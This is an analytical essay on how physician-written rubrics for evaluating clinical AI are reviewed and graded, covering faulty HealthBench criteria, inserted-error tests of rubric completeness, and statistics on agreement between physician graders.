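Physicians can endorse a criterion they would never have thought to include. Finding out what they would have included requires asking them to write their own rubrics, as Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) did in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. They were testing software that turns recorded medical visits into notes for the patient's chart. For each of 823 visits, two clinicians independently read the transcript, picked the best and worst of several AI-written notes, and wrote a rubric that a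 model could use to score other notes.

The researchers then generated ten notes per encounter with each of seven versions of the software, had a model score them against both rubrics, and compared the resulting rankings. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the last three versions, the median tau between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, the rubrics therefore put roughly 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

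Tau had been higher for the first four versions, at 0.47 to 0.57. Shah and colleagues attribute much of the fall to scores bunching near the top. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of scores reached 100%, so small differences decided the ranking. Their explanation is convincing because the same rubrics were used for all seven versions, so growing differences between the clinicians' standards can't explain the fall. The earlier figures are probably a better guide to how much the rubrics differed. Even those figures mean that roughly a quarter of pairs came out in opposite orders.

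Parts of the design probably raised agreement. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the existing chart, the median rubric had only five criteria, and clinicians could start from a pre-filled rubric. But Shah and colleagues accepted a rubric only if it consistently scored its author's favourite note above the least favourite, which may have lowered agreement by forcing clinicians to exaggerate small differences. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reviewer who sometimes felt they were looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring system.

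A tau of about 0.4 and an approval rate of 93.6% are not on the same scale, and visit notes are a different task from health advice. The two results are also compatible, because one clinician might reward a note for recording the dose and another for recording the follow-up date, yet each might endorse the other's criterion. Researchers could test this directly by having clinicians write their own rubrics, swap them, and say which of the other's criteria they accept. Shah and colleagues do not report trying this.

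Approving a criterion is also easier than writing one, because the physician only has to notice nothing wrong, rather than think of the issue, recall the facts and decide how much they matter. People also tend to stay close to whatever they see first, which psychologists call anchoring. Hisada and colleagues added a second review partly because a specialist might anchor on the source text or the model's draft, but the second reviewers were looking at finished wording too. They had 15 minutes to read the conversation, review about 13 criteria and grade an answer, which works out to around 70 seconds per criterion, enough to catch a strange sentence but probably not to look up a dose.

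Anchoring may be even stronger for omissions. Physicians could add criteria to JHealthBench-L, but only ten of the 1,022 criteria in the final version are new. Perhaps the rubrics were nearly complete, but it seems at least as likely that a form listing existing criteria doesn't prompt physicians to ask what is missing.

However, reviewers don't approve everything they review. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, physicians rejected 60 of 110 model-written cases and edited 24 of the 50 they kept, leaving 26 unchanged. Approval was lower than for individual criteria partly because a whole case gives a reviewer more to object to than a single sentence does. At 93.6% approval per criterion, only about 42% of 13-criterion rubrics would have no flags, assuming flags are independent.

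Reviewers can reduce anchoring by writing down what a good answer needs before they see the rubric. This need not take very long. Clinicians in the 823-encounter study averaged 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, including reading the case and comparing notes, not much longer than the 15 minutes budgeted for a Japanese review.

Organisers can also plant a few criteria they know are faulty, such as one that contains a tenfold dosing error or rewards dangerous advice. Neither Hisada and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report doing this. A 94% approval rate is good evidence that most of the criteria are sound if reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted faults, but if they catch only six, many of those approvals may mean only that the criterion sounded plausible.

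## Faults that reviewers find in physician-written criteria

HealthBench contains some faulty criteria that organisers could use to test their reviewers. One criterion gives 10 points to an answer that "incorrectly" says an unknown herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines. Another deducts 8 points for telling a user what to do while an ambulance is on its way. Hisada and colleagues describe these and other faults that came up during the Japanese review.

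### Contradictions and inverted points

The sertraline rubric has 21 criteria, some of which conflict. One awards 7 points and another deducts 10 for much the same advice, so an answer that tells the mother to skip a dose, without mentioning her psychiatrist, meets both and scores −3. An answer that tells her always to see a healthcare provider before changing her schedule loses 8, so on these criteria alone the more cautious answer scores lower. The caffeine criteria also conflict, since suggesting caffeine to counter drowsiness earns 5 points but recommending more of it during breastfeeding loses 9.

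Hisada and colleagues attribute these conflicts to HealthBench merging rubrics from several physicians. The two Japanese reviewers each caught a different conflict. One objected to the points for split dosing, and the other rewrote the caffeine penalty. In this case, at least, their objections differed because each reviewer missed a real fault, not because of taste.

The ambulance criterion belongs to a conversation about a patient with severe chest pain and falling blood pressure. It describes good advice, such as following the dispatcher's instructions and staying on the line, but carries −8 points, which the adjudicators changed to +8. As with the sertraline criterion, matching verdicts would not have revealed the mistake.

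A badly worded criterion in the migraine rubric gives 10 points for "incorrectly" saying that the mix can't definitely cure migraines. That statement is correct, so a literal grader would never award the points. A neighbouring criterion gives 2 points for a concise answer that the mix can cure migraines. On these two criteria, a literal grader would therefore score the false answer above the true one.

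### Unfinished, unjudgeable and duplicated criteria

One criterion, worth −7, reads in full: "Uses heavily technical terms like." The examples are missing, but this fault is fairly harmless because most graders would guess what the physician meant.

One 5-point criterion requires an answer to contain no factually incorrect information. A reviewer proposed deleting it as impossible to judge and redundant alongside the more specific criteria, but the adjudicators kept it. The same sentence appears in eight of the 79 Japanese rubrics, so it is probably one of HealthBench's consensus criteria. If so, it had passed the two-thirds vote on relevance.

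HealthBench's grading data give the reviewer some support. *Position* tabulates 5,105 graded items on factual accuracy, each with verdicts from two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 25% of them, only slightly more than the 22.5% for all consensus criteria. But when one physician marked an answer "not met", meaning it contained an error, the other agreed only 42% of the time, compared with about 51% for "not met" verdicts overall.

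The Japanese reviewers also found pairs of criteria that reward an answer for including something and penalise it for leaving the same thing out. In a rubric about leg cramps, an answer earns 9 points for advising the user to seek care within a few days if severe cramps persist, and loses 9 for failing to. It earns 10 points for advising immediate care if there are signs of a blood clot, and loses 10 for failing to. An answer with both pieces of advice gets 19 points and an answer with neither gets −19. The haemophilia rubric has the same pattern, which is why an answer there lost so many points for omitting one sentence about calling for help.

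A physician could duplicate a criterion deliberately, since HealthBench caps each criterion at 10 points and a mirrored pair can make a dangerous omission a 20-point difference. Nothing in the leg-cramp rubric indicates that its writers intended this, and the adjudicators deleted both negative criteria. Mirrored pairs also distort agreement statistics, because they count two physicians' agreement or disagreement about one piece of advice twice.

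### Disputed content

Some objections are closer to differences of opinion. In one example, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two criteria give 7 points each for listing screenings for other conditions, from diabetes to hearing loss, and for general lifestyle advice. Four other criteria in the same rubric penalise straying from the question. A reviewer rewrote the two criteria that award points to cover warning symptoms of bowel disease and the follow-up of stool tests. The contradiction is a clear fault, but another physician might have dropped the penalties instead, reasoning that a 50-year-old would benefit from the longer list.

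Reviewers also doubted the medical evidence for two criteria in the leg-cramp rubric. One gives 5 points to answers that list low calcium, magnesium or potassium among the causes, and the other deducts 7 points from answers that recommend applying something cold. The adjudicators kept both criteria and attached notes. More votes from physicians would show how many share these doubts, but deciding whether the doubts are justified requires looking at the evidence.

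### Why the faults give no error rate for HealthBench

Hisada and colleagues trace roughly a third of 67 flagged items to HealthBench's original criteria, about five to the translation, and about 18 to the model's Japanese draft. They do not assign an origin to the remaining third or so.

A third of 67 is about 22, or 2% of the 1,020 criteria reviewed. The share of faulty criteria in HealthBench as a whole may be different, because the 79 conversations are not a random sample and the count leaves out any faults that the specialists had already fixed or that both reviewers missed.

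Counting changes to the text instead of flags gives a much larger number. Two language models each classified every difference between the translated and final criteria twice. All four runs labelled 58 criteria as general improvements, unrelated to Japan, and about 20 of these were medical corrections. Another 104 criteria received that label from at least one run but not all four. General improvements therefore make up between 6% and 16% of the final criteria, depending on how one treats the disagreements. Some of these edits only made a sound criterion clearer, so this range is no better as an error rate than the count of flags.

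### What the drafting model caught

When GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese criteria, it could not delete, merge or split them, but it could mark a case for human review. It marked five cases, and in four of them a physician later deleted or revised the criterion the model had flagged.

The model caught the unfinished sentence about technical terms and the conflict in the migraine criterion, both of which are visible without comparing one criterion with another. Hisada and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it also flagged the conflict in the sertraline rubric. They say it did when describing the case, but omit this flag from their closing tally. If the model did flag the conflict, the flag had no immediate effect, because the specialist adopted the model's draft anyway and the reviewers had to catch the problem.

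Only physicians caught clinical redundancy, such as the mirrored criteria, drafts that demanded too much, and the ambulance criterion's inverted points. Models are therefore useful for an inexpensive first pass, but GPT-5.5 also created work. The flagged items that came from its draft, about 18 in all, included leftover foreign assumptions and requirements that weren't in the original criterion. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better at both reviewing and drafting.

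### Checking criteria against published evidence

The doubts about leg cramps call for a different test, checking whether published sources support each medical claim. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* links each criterion that makes a medical claim to a dated version of a source and to the passage that supports it. Rubrics that physicians revise after the software agent's audit go through it again until they pass. Anyone who disputes a criterion can read the supporting passage, and organisers can find the affected criteria when a guideline changes.

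Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench should be based on clinical practice guidelines rather than expert opinion. Guidelines are recommendations that professional societies and health authorities draw up from a review of the evidence. Relying on individual opinion, they say, risks building one physician's habits or one region's customs into the score. The sertraline rubric shows this risk, since its points depend on which physician's view a grader applies.

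HealthBench Professional does well by this standard, since guidelines support about 86% of its clinical criteria. The other 14% or so should not be read as an error rate, because the test can't judge a criterion on a question that no guideline covers. A criterion that a guideline contradicts may well be wrong, so a study that uses this test should report the two outcomes separately.

*Position* notes that guidelines seldom say what to do when a patient doesn't take the recommended drugs, or when one drug is causing the symptoms that another is treating. In its example, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet. Her physician recognised that diltiazem, a heart drug, was causing the swelling, so he replaced it and reduced the diuretic she was taking for the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that cites guidelines, recommended increasing the diuretic. A criterion based on the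 same guidelines could have rewarded that advice.

Official drug labels are an even poorer standard for checking criteria because they omit off-label use, which accounts for 30% to 80% of prescriptions in some fields. *Position* tested this with a published case in which ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, resolved a woman's recurrent pancreatitis. Given the drug's label, Google's Gemini confirmed the wrong answer, that the drug would be ineffective. When the researchers attached the case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty". One case report is weak evidence, but the example shows that a criterion can fail a check because of the document it is checked against.

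Guidelines also differ between countries. The Japanese team replaced American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones, and about a third of the final criteria (335 of 1,022) contain changes specific to Japan. In a chest-pain conversation written in Brazilian Portuguese, the original rubric requires Brazilian emergency numbers and penalises answers that don't tell the user to take aspirin. One AI answer scored 0.51 under a direct translation of that rubric and 0.84 under the Japanese version. Physicians in São Paulo and Tokyo could reasonably cite local sources to support different views on whether to endorse the original criteria.

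An evidence check is best used alongside physician review. It could settle whether low magnesium causes cramps, but it would not detect mirrored criteria or an inverted sign, and it would help little with criteria about tone or length.

### Errors that no criterion covers

Checking each criterion with physicians or against guidelines doesn't show which criteria are missing. If a rubric never mentions a drug's maximum dose, reviewers can endorse every criterion and graders can agree on every verdict, but an answer that recommends a fatal dose can still get full marks.

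Farrow and colleagues measured how often rubrics miss errors by inserting errors into answers and checking whether the score fell. They had OpenAI's o3 answer 500 HealthBench conversations. Two models then identified which of 13 error types could apply to each answer, and only the types that both identified were used. Another model inserted one error without using the rubric, changing as little else as possible. To insert a wrong dose, for example, it could replace at most six tokens (words or parts of words). Automatic checks and a model judge rejected edits that were too extensive or medically trivial. GPT-4.1 then graded the original and edited answers separately.

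Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, four medical students and a pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs of answers. Each pair had two reviewers, who judged whether the edit could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They said yes in 80.3% of reviews. The table compares their judgments with the scores for some of the error types.

| Inserted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Edited answer scored higher | Reviews saying it could change care |
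|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 94% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 94% |
| Important step left out | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 94% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Wrong threshold or target | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 100% |
| Fabricated evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 50% |
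| All 13 types | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 80% |

The edited answer scored lower on HealthBench's rubrics in only 31.1% of pairs, and this probably overstates how many errors the rubrics caught. The edited answer scored higher in 11.2% of pairs. A fabricated study might satisfy a criterion that requires evidence, but many of these higher scores are probably noise, with the grader giving different verdicts on criteria that the edit did not affect. If noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score, subtracting the 11.2% suggests that the errors themselves lowered it in about 20% of pairs. For wrong doses, the same subtraction leaves about 8%, although every reviewer who saw a wrong dose thought it could change the patient's care.

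An unchanged score doesn't prove that a criterion is missing, because the grader may have overlooked an error that a criterion covered. Farrow and colleagues tested this by regrading a similar set of 2,039 pairs with two other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 each scored the original higher in about 40% of pairs, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1. Better grading helps, but an unchanged score was still the most common result with every grader.

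A separate experiment provides more direct evidence. It used model-written rubrics for short medical questions, each with a correct answer and a false one. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the two answers tied in 39% of the hardest pairs, up from 3.6%. Broad criteria about accuracy or completeness did not make up for the loss. In HealthBench, conversation-specific criteria were also better than the consensus criteria at distinguishing the original answer from the edited one.

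HealthBench Professional missed even more, with scores unchanged in 89.2% of pairs and the original scoring higher in only 7.0%. Physicians had reviewed every task in that benchmark, and most of its clinical criteria have guideline support, but carefully reviewing the criteria on a list evidently does little to make the list complete. The benchmark averages only about two criteria per task, compared with about 11 in HealthBench.

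These errors were artificial, and their mix of types may not match the mistakes that models actually make. The overall figure of 57.7% is therefore not a measure of the share of real errors that HealthBench misses. The differences between error types are probably more reliable, since the ranking was similar in HealthBench and LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from online medical cases. Rubric authors tend to anticipate the main treatment and the need for urgent care, but they rarely anticipate every number an answer might contain.

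When Farrow and colleagues added general criteria for each error type, these caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but the grader also often marked real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. Checking each claim by web search caught roughly 78% of the inserted errors in a sample of answer pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of the flagged claims were wrong.

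Stating the correct fact in the criterion is more promising when the author can predict which facts matter. An answer with a dose ten times too high meets a criterion that asks only for "a specific dose", and a reviewer could easily endorse that criterion without noticing the problem. Stating the correct range would exclude every wrong dose. Physicians can look for such gaps by inserting a few errors they consider serious into a good answer and grading it again. If the score stays the same, they should check whether any criterion mentions the facts they changed.

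## Having physicians grade the same answer against the same criterion

Even a medically sound criterion can be hard to apply. To check whether physicians apply a criterion consistently, researchers have at least two of them independently grade the same answer against it, then count how often their verdicts match. In HealthBench, ClinConsensus and JHealthBench-L, the verdicts matched on roughly three items in four.

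### Setting up the grading

The choice of answers matters as much as the choice of graders. If every answer comes from a strong model, nearly all verdicts may be "met", and the exercise hardly tests whether physicians recognise the same failures. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* used answers from five models whose accuracy ranged from 17.8% to 66.0%. It also drew 80% of its sample from questions on which no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, since those answers were more likely to be wrong or hard to judge. The resulting agreement rate applies only to that mix, though, and physicians might agree more or less often on answers from a model that people actually use.

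Each answer needs at least two graders, and it helps to rotate them so that every physician overlaps with several others. In the German study, all ten physicians graded the same 200 questions, and nine of them divided another 3,600 so that two graded each one. Researchers can compare any two physicians on the 1,000 answers to the shared questions, which would expose an unusually strict grader. This design took about 9,200 question ratings plus some tie-breaking, whereas having all ten physicians grade everything would have taken 38,000.

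Organisers should finalise the wording of the criteria before grading starts, because two verdicts can show agreement on a criterion only if both physicians graded the same wording. In JHealthBench-L, physicians reviewed the rubric and graded an answer in the same session, and for 66 of the 977 items with two verdicts, the two physicians graded different wordings. Hisada and colleagues report 75.6% agreement on the 911 items with identical wording and 74.4% on all 977, which implies only about 58% agreement on the 66. Some of that drop probably occurred because physicians tend to rewrite criteria that are already unclear.

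The form should also let a physician decline to judge. The German physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise, and did so more often on questions they considered difficult. Studies that allow this should report the number of abstentions, because leaving out hard items raises the measured agreement.

Finally, organisers need to keep the original verdicts, as in a review of the criteria. In JHealthBench-L, the final verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.858 with one physician's original verdicts and 0.898 with the other's, but the two physicians' original verdicts had a macro-F1 of only 0.756 with each other. Both physicians had helped shape the final verdicts, so publishing only the two higher figures would make the grading look much more consistent than it was.

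### HealthBench's grading data

HealthBench's grading data cover many answers with few graders each. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts on consensus criteria from 186 physicians, an average of about 327 each. Of the 29,511 items, 94.1% had exactly two graders and the rest had three to five. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the items, or about 6,600.

Disagreement varied only moderately with the subject of the criteria. Across the seven clusters into which Borgohain and Mariathas divide the items, physicians disagreed least about hedging (how an answer expresses uncertainty), at 19.2%, and most about context seeking (whether it asks for missing information), at 30.0%. They disagreed about emergency referrals 25.8% of the time. That this is higher than for hedging is a little surprising, since a referral is fairly concrete advice, but the consensus criterion on referrals also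 requires the advice to come early and clearly, which leaves room for judgment.

Agreement looks weaker when measured by macro-F1, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians across HealthBench's themes. Agnoli and colleagues obtained 0.681 in their sample of 3,000 graded examples. If both graders said "met" at the same rate, HealthBench's range corresponds to a kappa of 0.14 to 0.46. In the lowest-scoring theme, then, physicians did only slightly better than chance at agreeing on which answers met a criterion, even though their verdicts matched at least 70% of the time in every cluster.

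### Agreement in ClinConsensus and JHealthBench-L

*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark from Alibaba with 30 criteria per case, compares two groups of physicians who graded 11 models' answers to the same 250 cases, giving 82,500 matched verdicts per group. The first group had 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and ten attending physicians. The second had 45 physicians, all more senior than residents: 39 attending physicians, five associate chiefs and one chief.

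| Model that wrote the answers | Macro-F1 between groups | Graders in group 1 | Graders in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.837 | 16 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.812 | 8 | 21 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.803 | 9 | 25 |
| Baichuan M3 | 0.791 | 15 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 0.783 | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.766 | 10 | 4 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 0.762 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.760 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 0.754 | 17 | 7 |
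| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.715 | 16 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.706 | 12 | 5 |

Group 1 marked 51.0% of items "met" and group 2 marked 54.3%. At those rates, the average of 0.772 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54 and matching verdicts on about 77% of items.

The differences in agreement between models may come partly from the grading teams. The four models with the highest agreement are also the only four for which more than 20 physicians in group 2 graded answers. The other seven had between four and 12 graders in that group. If five physicians divided Kimi K2.5's answers equally, each would have given 1,500 verdicts, so a single unusual grader could have affected a fifth of the comparison. *ClinConsensus* suggests instead that some models write answers that are harder to grade, because the answers are plausible but leave important details implicit.

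Low averages mostly reflect a minority of cases with very poor agreement. Macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in 5.3% to 6.5% of cases for the three models at the top of the table, but in 28.4% for Kimi K2.5 and 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, about a patient with diabetes who had chest tightness and had nearly fainted, the groups' macro-F1 was 0.921 for Grok's answer and 0.253 for Claude's, which means they disagreed on at most two of the 30 criteria for Grok's answer and on 20 to 22 for Claude's. The same rubric can produce near-perfect agreement on one answer and very little on another, which is a good reason to test a criterion on several answers.

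The groups' difference in seniority had little effect on how strict they were overall. Mismatches went both ways, with only the senior group saying "met" on about 13% of items and only the junior group doing so on about 10%. Seniority could still have changed which answers each group accepted. Testing this would require comparing agreement between the groups with agreement between two physicians in the same group, but *ClinConsensus* reports only agreement between the groups.

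JHealthBench-L is much smaller, but it compares individual physicians and shows how their disagreements affect scores. Each conversation had one answer, written by Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6, and two of eight physicians graded it. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, which leaves about three disputed verdicts on a typical rubric of 13 criteria. Across 78 conversations, their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average. That is large for a benchmark on which 18 models scored between 0.285 and 0.627.

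Averaging over conversations removes much of this noise. If neither physician is consistently more lenient, differences of this size would leave their averages over 78 conversations only about 0.03 apart. So physicians who agree this often can rank models that are far apart, but one physician's score for a single answer is not very informative. The noise in single scores matters more when developers use rubric scores as training rewards, because each answer then receives its own reward.

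### Why the figures can't be ranked

Several other studies report higher agreement but measured something different. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of AI "doctor agents" in simulated consultations, two physicians judged the diagnoses in 80 outputs against supplied reference material. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, three physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged 1,296 items. An asterisk marks a value calculated from published figures.

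| Study | What was compared | Share "met" or correct | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Individual physicians, consensus criteria | 77.0% | 77.5%* | 0.36* |
| *ClinConsensus* | Two groups, 30 criteria per case | 51.0% and 54.3% | 77%* | 0.54* |
| JHealthBench-L | Individual physicians, about 13 criteria per case | 48.2% | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| German clinical questions | Individual physicians, whole answers | 17.8% to 66.0%, by model | – | 0.61 |
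| *MedEvoEval* | Two physicians, diagnoses | About 50%* | 91.25% | 0.82 |
| Evidence-traceable benchmark | Each physician against colleagues' combined verdicts | About 28%* | 92.3% | 0.81 |

The first three rows differ much more in kappa than in raw agreement, because HealthBench's verdicts are the most skewed towards "met".

The last row is high partly because the evidence-traceable benchmark compared each physician with a reference that combined the other two physicians' verdicts, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. Combining verdicts removes some individual mistakes, so a physician usually agrees more with a combined verdict than with a colleague's. In the German study, mean kappa was 0.61 between individual physicians and 0.71 between each physician and the consensus of the others. The imaginary physicians who are each right 90% of the time agree with each other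 on 82% of items and with this kind of reference on 88%. If half the answers deserve "met", their kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.76 with no change in their accuracy.

Agreement also depends on what physicians are asked to judge. The German physicians and those in *MedEvoEval* judged a whole answer or diagnosis with reference material in front of them, which is probably easier than deciding whether a long reply seeks enough context. The number of possible grades also affects agreement. The *MedEvoEval* physicians gave the same grade to 91.25% of diagnoses when they had two grades to choose from, but to only 71.25% when they had five. HealthBench graders have only two options, so their agreement might be considerably lower on a finer scale.

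Even within one study, agreement depends on the type of criterion. In the evidence-traceable benchmark, the physicians' mean macro-F1 was 0.962 for criteria about clinical calculations, 0.809 for recommendations and 0.801 for applying evidence to the patient. For applying evidence, individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, well below the overall mean kappa of 0.81. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so differences between models can't explain the gap. A benchmark could raise its overall agreement by including more criteria about calculations.

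The choice of conversations may explain part of the difference between HealthBench and its Japanese adaptation. HealthBench's physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.681 in the sample of 3,000, compared with 0.756 for the Japanese physicians. But when Hisada and colleagues looked up HealthBench's original physician verdicts for 52 of the conversations they had adapted, the macro-F1 was 0.728. That figure is based on only 412 items, so it could easily be off by 0.05 in either direction, and the two sets of physicians graded different answers against different criteria. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to more consistent Japanese physicians or clearer revised rubrics.

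The graders' preparation also differed. The German physicians received written guidelines but had no discussion or joint practice. The Japanese physicians had just reviewed the criteria they were applying, which could have made them more careful or more inclined to grade according to their own objections to them. *ClinConsensus* lists one to seven "checkers" per group for each model, in addition to the graders. If the checkers corrected verdicts before the comparison, the paper's figures overstate how often two physicians would agree unaided.

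The table includes no figure from Zhou and colleagues' study of MedRealMM, their benchmark of Chinese online consultations. A panel of physicians graded 1,797 criteria in 200 cases, but the published AC1 values compare the panel only with model graders. These values don't show how well the physicians agreed with each other, because a panel could match a model closely after its members had settled many disagreements among themselves.

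### What two graders per item can't show

Readers can learn little about a particular criterion from an overall agreement rate. In HealthBench, physicians graded each consensus criterion on about 870 items on average, which is enough to estimate its agreement rate to within about 3 percentage points if the items are independent. In *ClinConsensus*, a criterion written for one case has only 11 answers to compare. If the groups matched on eight of them, the true agreement rate could be from about 39% to 94%. JHealthBench-L has only one answer per criterion, so a match is weak evidence of agreement, since two physicians who decided by tossing coins would match half the time.

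Estimating agreement on one criterion to within 10 points takes about 67 answers, each graded by two physicians, if agreement is close to HealthBench's. Physicians can grade the same answers against every criterion in a rubric, but a rubric of 11 criteria would still require nearly 1,500 verdicts for a single conversation. Organisers will usually have to pool similar conversation-specific criteria, such as all those that require a dose, and the pooled result may not hold for each criterion.

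Even with more answers, a split between two graders would not show how physicians in general would divide on an item. If a share $q$ of all physicians would mark an item "met", two physicians chosen at random disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. HealthBench's 22.5% disagreement could therefore mean that about 13% of physicians would dissent from the majority on every item, or that physicians are evenly divided on 45% of items and unanimous on the rest.

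If a small minority of physicians dissents on every item, a majority vote among several physicians will usually settle the verdict. If physicians are evenly divided on nearly half the items, more votes won't settle those items, and organisers need to look at the criteria or the conversations instead. The actual pattern of disagreement is probably somewhere between these two.

Adding a third grader to every item would barely help distinguish the two scenarios, because about 34% of items would have a split verdict in both. With four graders, 2–2 splits would occur on about 8% of items in the first scenario and 17% in the second. Few HealthBench items have that many graders, since the 5.9% with more than two average only about three. Organisers who can't afford four graders for every item could use them on a random subset, much as the German study did with its 200 shared questions.

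Borgohain and Mariathas point out that no physician graded the same HealthBench item twice, so some of the 22.5% may come from physicians who would change their own verdicts on another day. Organisers can check by mixing a few dozen items that the physicians have already graded into a later session. If physicians reverse 10% of their own verdicts at random, even two physicians with identical standards would disagree on about 10% of items.

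## Finding the sources of disagreement

HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of graded items. To reduce that figure, organisers need to know why physicians disagree, because retraining a few strict graders won't help if the problem is a vague criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition and found that neither the physician nor the criterion accounts for much of the disagreement. They conclude that the ceiling on agreement is "largely structural", but their data don't support a claim that strong.

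### How variance decomposition works

Each "met" verdict counts as 1 and each "not met" as 0. If a share $p$ of verdicts are "met", their variance is $p(1-p)$. This is zero when all the verdicts are the same and highest, at 0.25, when they are evenly divided. Variance decomposition measures how much of this variance is explained by something we know about each verdict, such as which criterion it belongs to.

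Suppose physicians give 100 verdicts on each of two criteria, and mark 90 as "met" on the first and 50 on the second. Overall, 70% of the verdicts are "met", so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance is 0.09 within the first criterion and 0.25 within the second, for an average of 0.17. The remaining 0.04 comes from one criterion being easier to meet than the other, so the criterion explains 0.04/0.21, or 19%, of the variance. Statisticians call the other 81% the residual.

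Borgohain and Mariathas did this for criteria and physicians at the same time, with the model

$$y = \mu + c + g + e$$

where $y$ is the verdict, $\mu$ is the overall average, $c$ is an adjustment for the criterion, $g$ is an adjustment for the physician, and $e$ is the residual.

| Source | Variance in verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

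Based on the square roots of the variances, a typical physician says "met" about 7 percentage points more or less often than average, while a typical criterion is about 17 points easier or harder than average. Physicians differ in leniency, but not enough to explain many disagreements. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

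### Explaining verdicts and explaining disagreement

The 15.8% shows only that some criteria are easier to meet than others, not that criteria cause 15.8% of the disagreement. In the example with two criteria, the criterion would explain 19% of the variance whether a pair of physicians agreed on every verdict or disagreed on dozens of them.

To study disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas scored each item 1 if its graders split and 0 if they were unanimous. The criterion explained 3.9% of the variance in these scores. Two other measures, which allow for how evenly the graders split and how many there were, both gave 3.6%, and a model designed for yes-or-no outcomes gave 6.9%. Knowing the criterion therefore helps very little in predicting whether physicians will split over an answer, though it helps a fair amount in predicting whether the answer passes.

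Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual for verdicts as two kinds of "noise", a term they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with patients who have chest pain. An example of stable pattern noise is a doctor who once missed a diagnosis in a farmer and might now always refer farmers for an angiogram. An example of occasion noise is that the same doctor might dismiss another patient's pain as a muscle strain because the clinic is running late. General differences in strictness are a third kind, level noise, and correspond to the 2.4%.

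But the model has no term for the answer, so its residual also contains real differences between good and bad answers. The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of their share. When two physicians grade the same item, the answer and the criterion are the same for both, so their verdicts can differ only because of differences between the physicians. The variance from those differences is half the disagreement rate, or 0.1125, which is 62% of the total. Leniency accounts for 2.4% of the total, so other differences between physicians account for about 60%. Subtracting that 60% from the residual leaves at least 22% of the total, or more than a quarter of the residual, for real differences between answers that both graders recognised.

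Some of the 60% also has a likely explanation. Borgohain and Mariathas mention among their limitations that adding a term for how each physician treats each criterion halves the criterion's share of the variance. This suggests that about 8% of the variance comes from individual physicians who consistently read a particular criterion more strictly or loosely than their colleagues. For instance, a physician might be strict about how early a referral has to appear and lenient about everything else. These differences are more than three times as large as those in general leniency, and giving physicians a few shared examples before grading might remove some of them.

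### Specialty, wording, quality and text

Borgohain and Mariathas tested several possible causes of disagreement, including medical specialty. Physicians were no more likely to agree when they graded within their own field. However, the dataset doesn't record physicians' fields, so the researchers inferred them from the conversations each physician graded. On average, only 42% of those conversations belonged to the inferred specialty. The researchers describe the test as underpowered, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

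A language model assigned each conversation to a specialty. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of items in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. Disagreement varied more across specialties than chance would produce, but no two specialties differed reliably after correction for the number of comparisons.

Evaluative wording had a small effect. Three language models classified the parts of each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (requiring a value judgment from the grader). Criteria with more normative wording produced more splits, but wording explained only about 1.2% of the variance. The classifications varied by model, with one labeling 91% of the parts normative and another 71%. Most parts of the 34 criteria were normative by majority vote, which left few other parts for comparison. A comparison with plainly factual criteria, such as "Mentions fluid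 resuscitation", might show a much larger effect.

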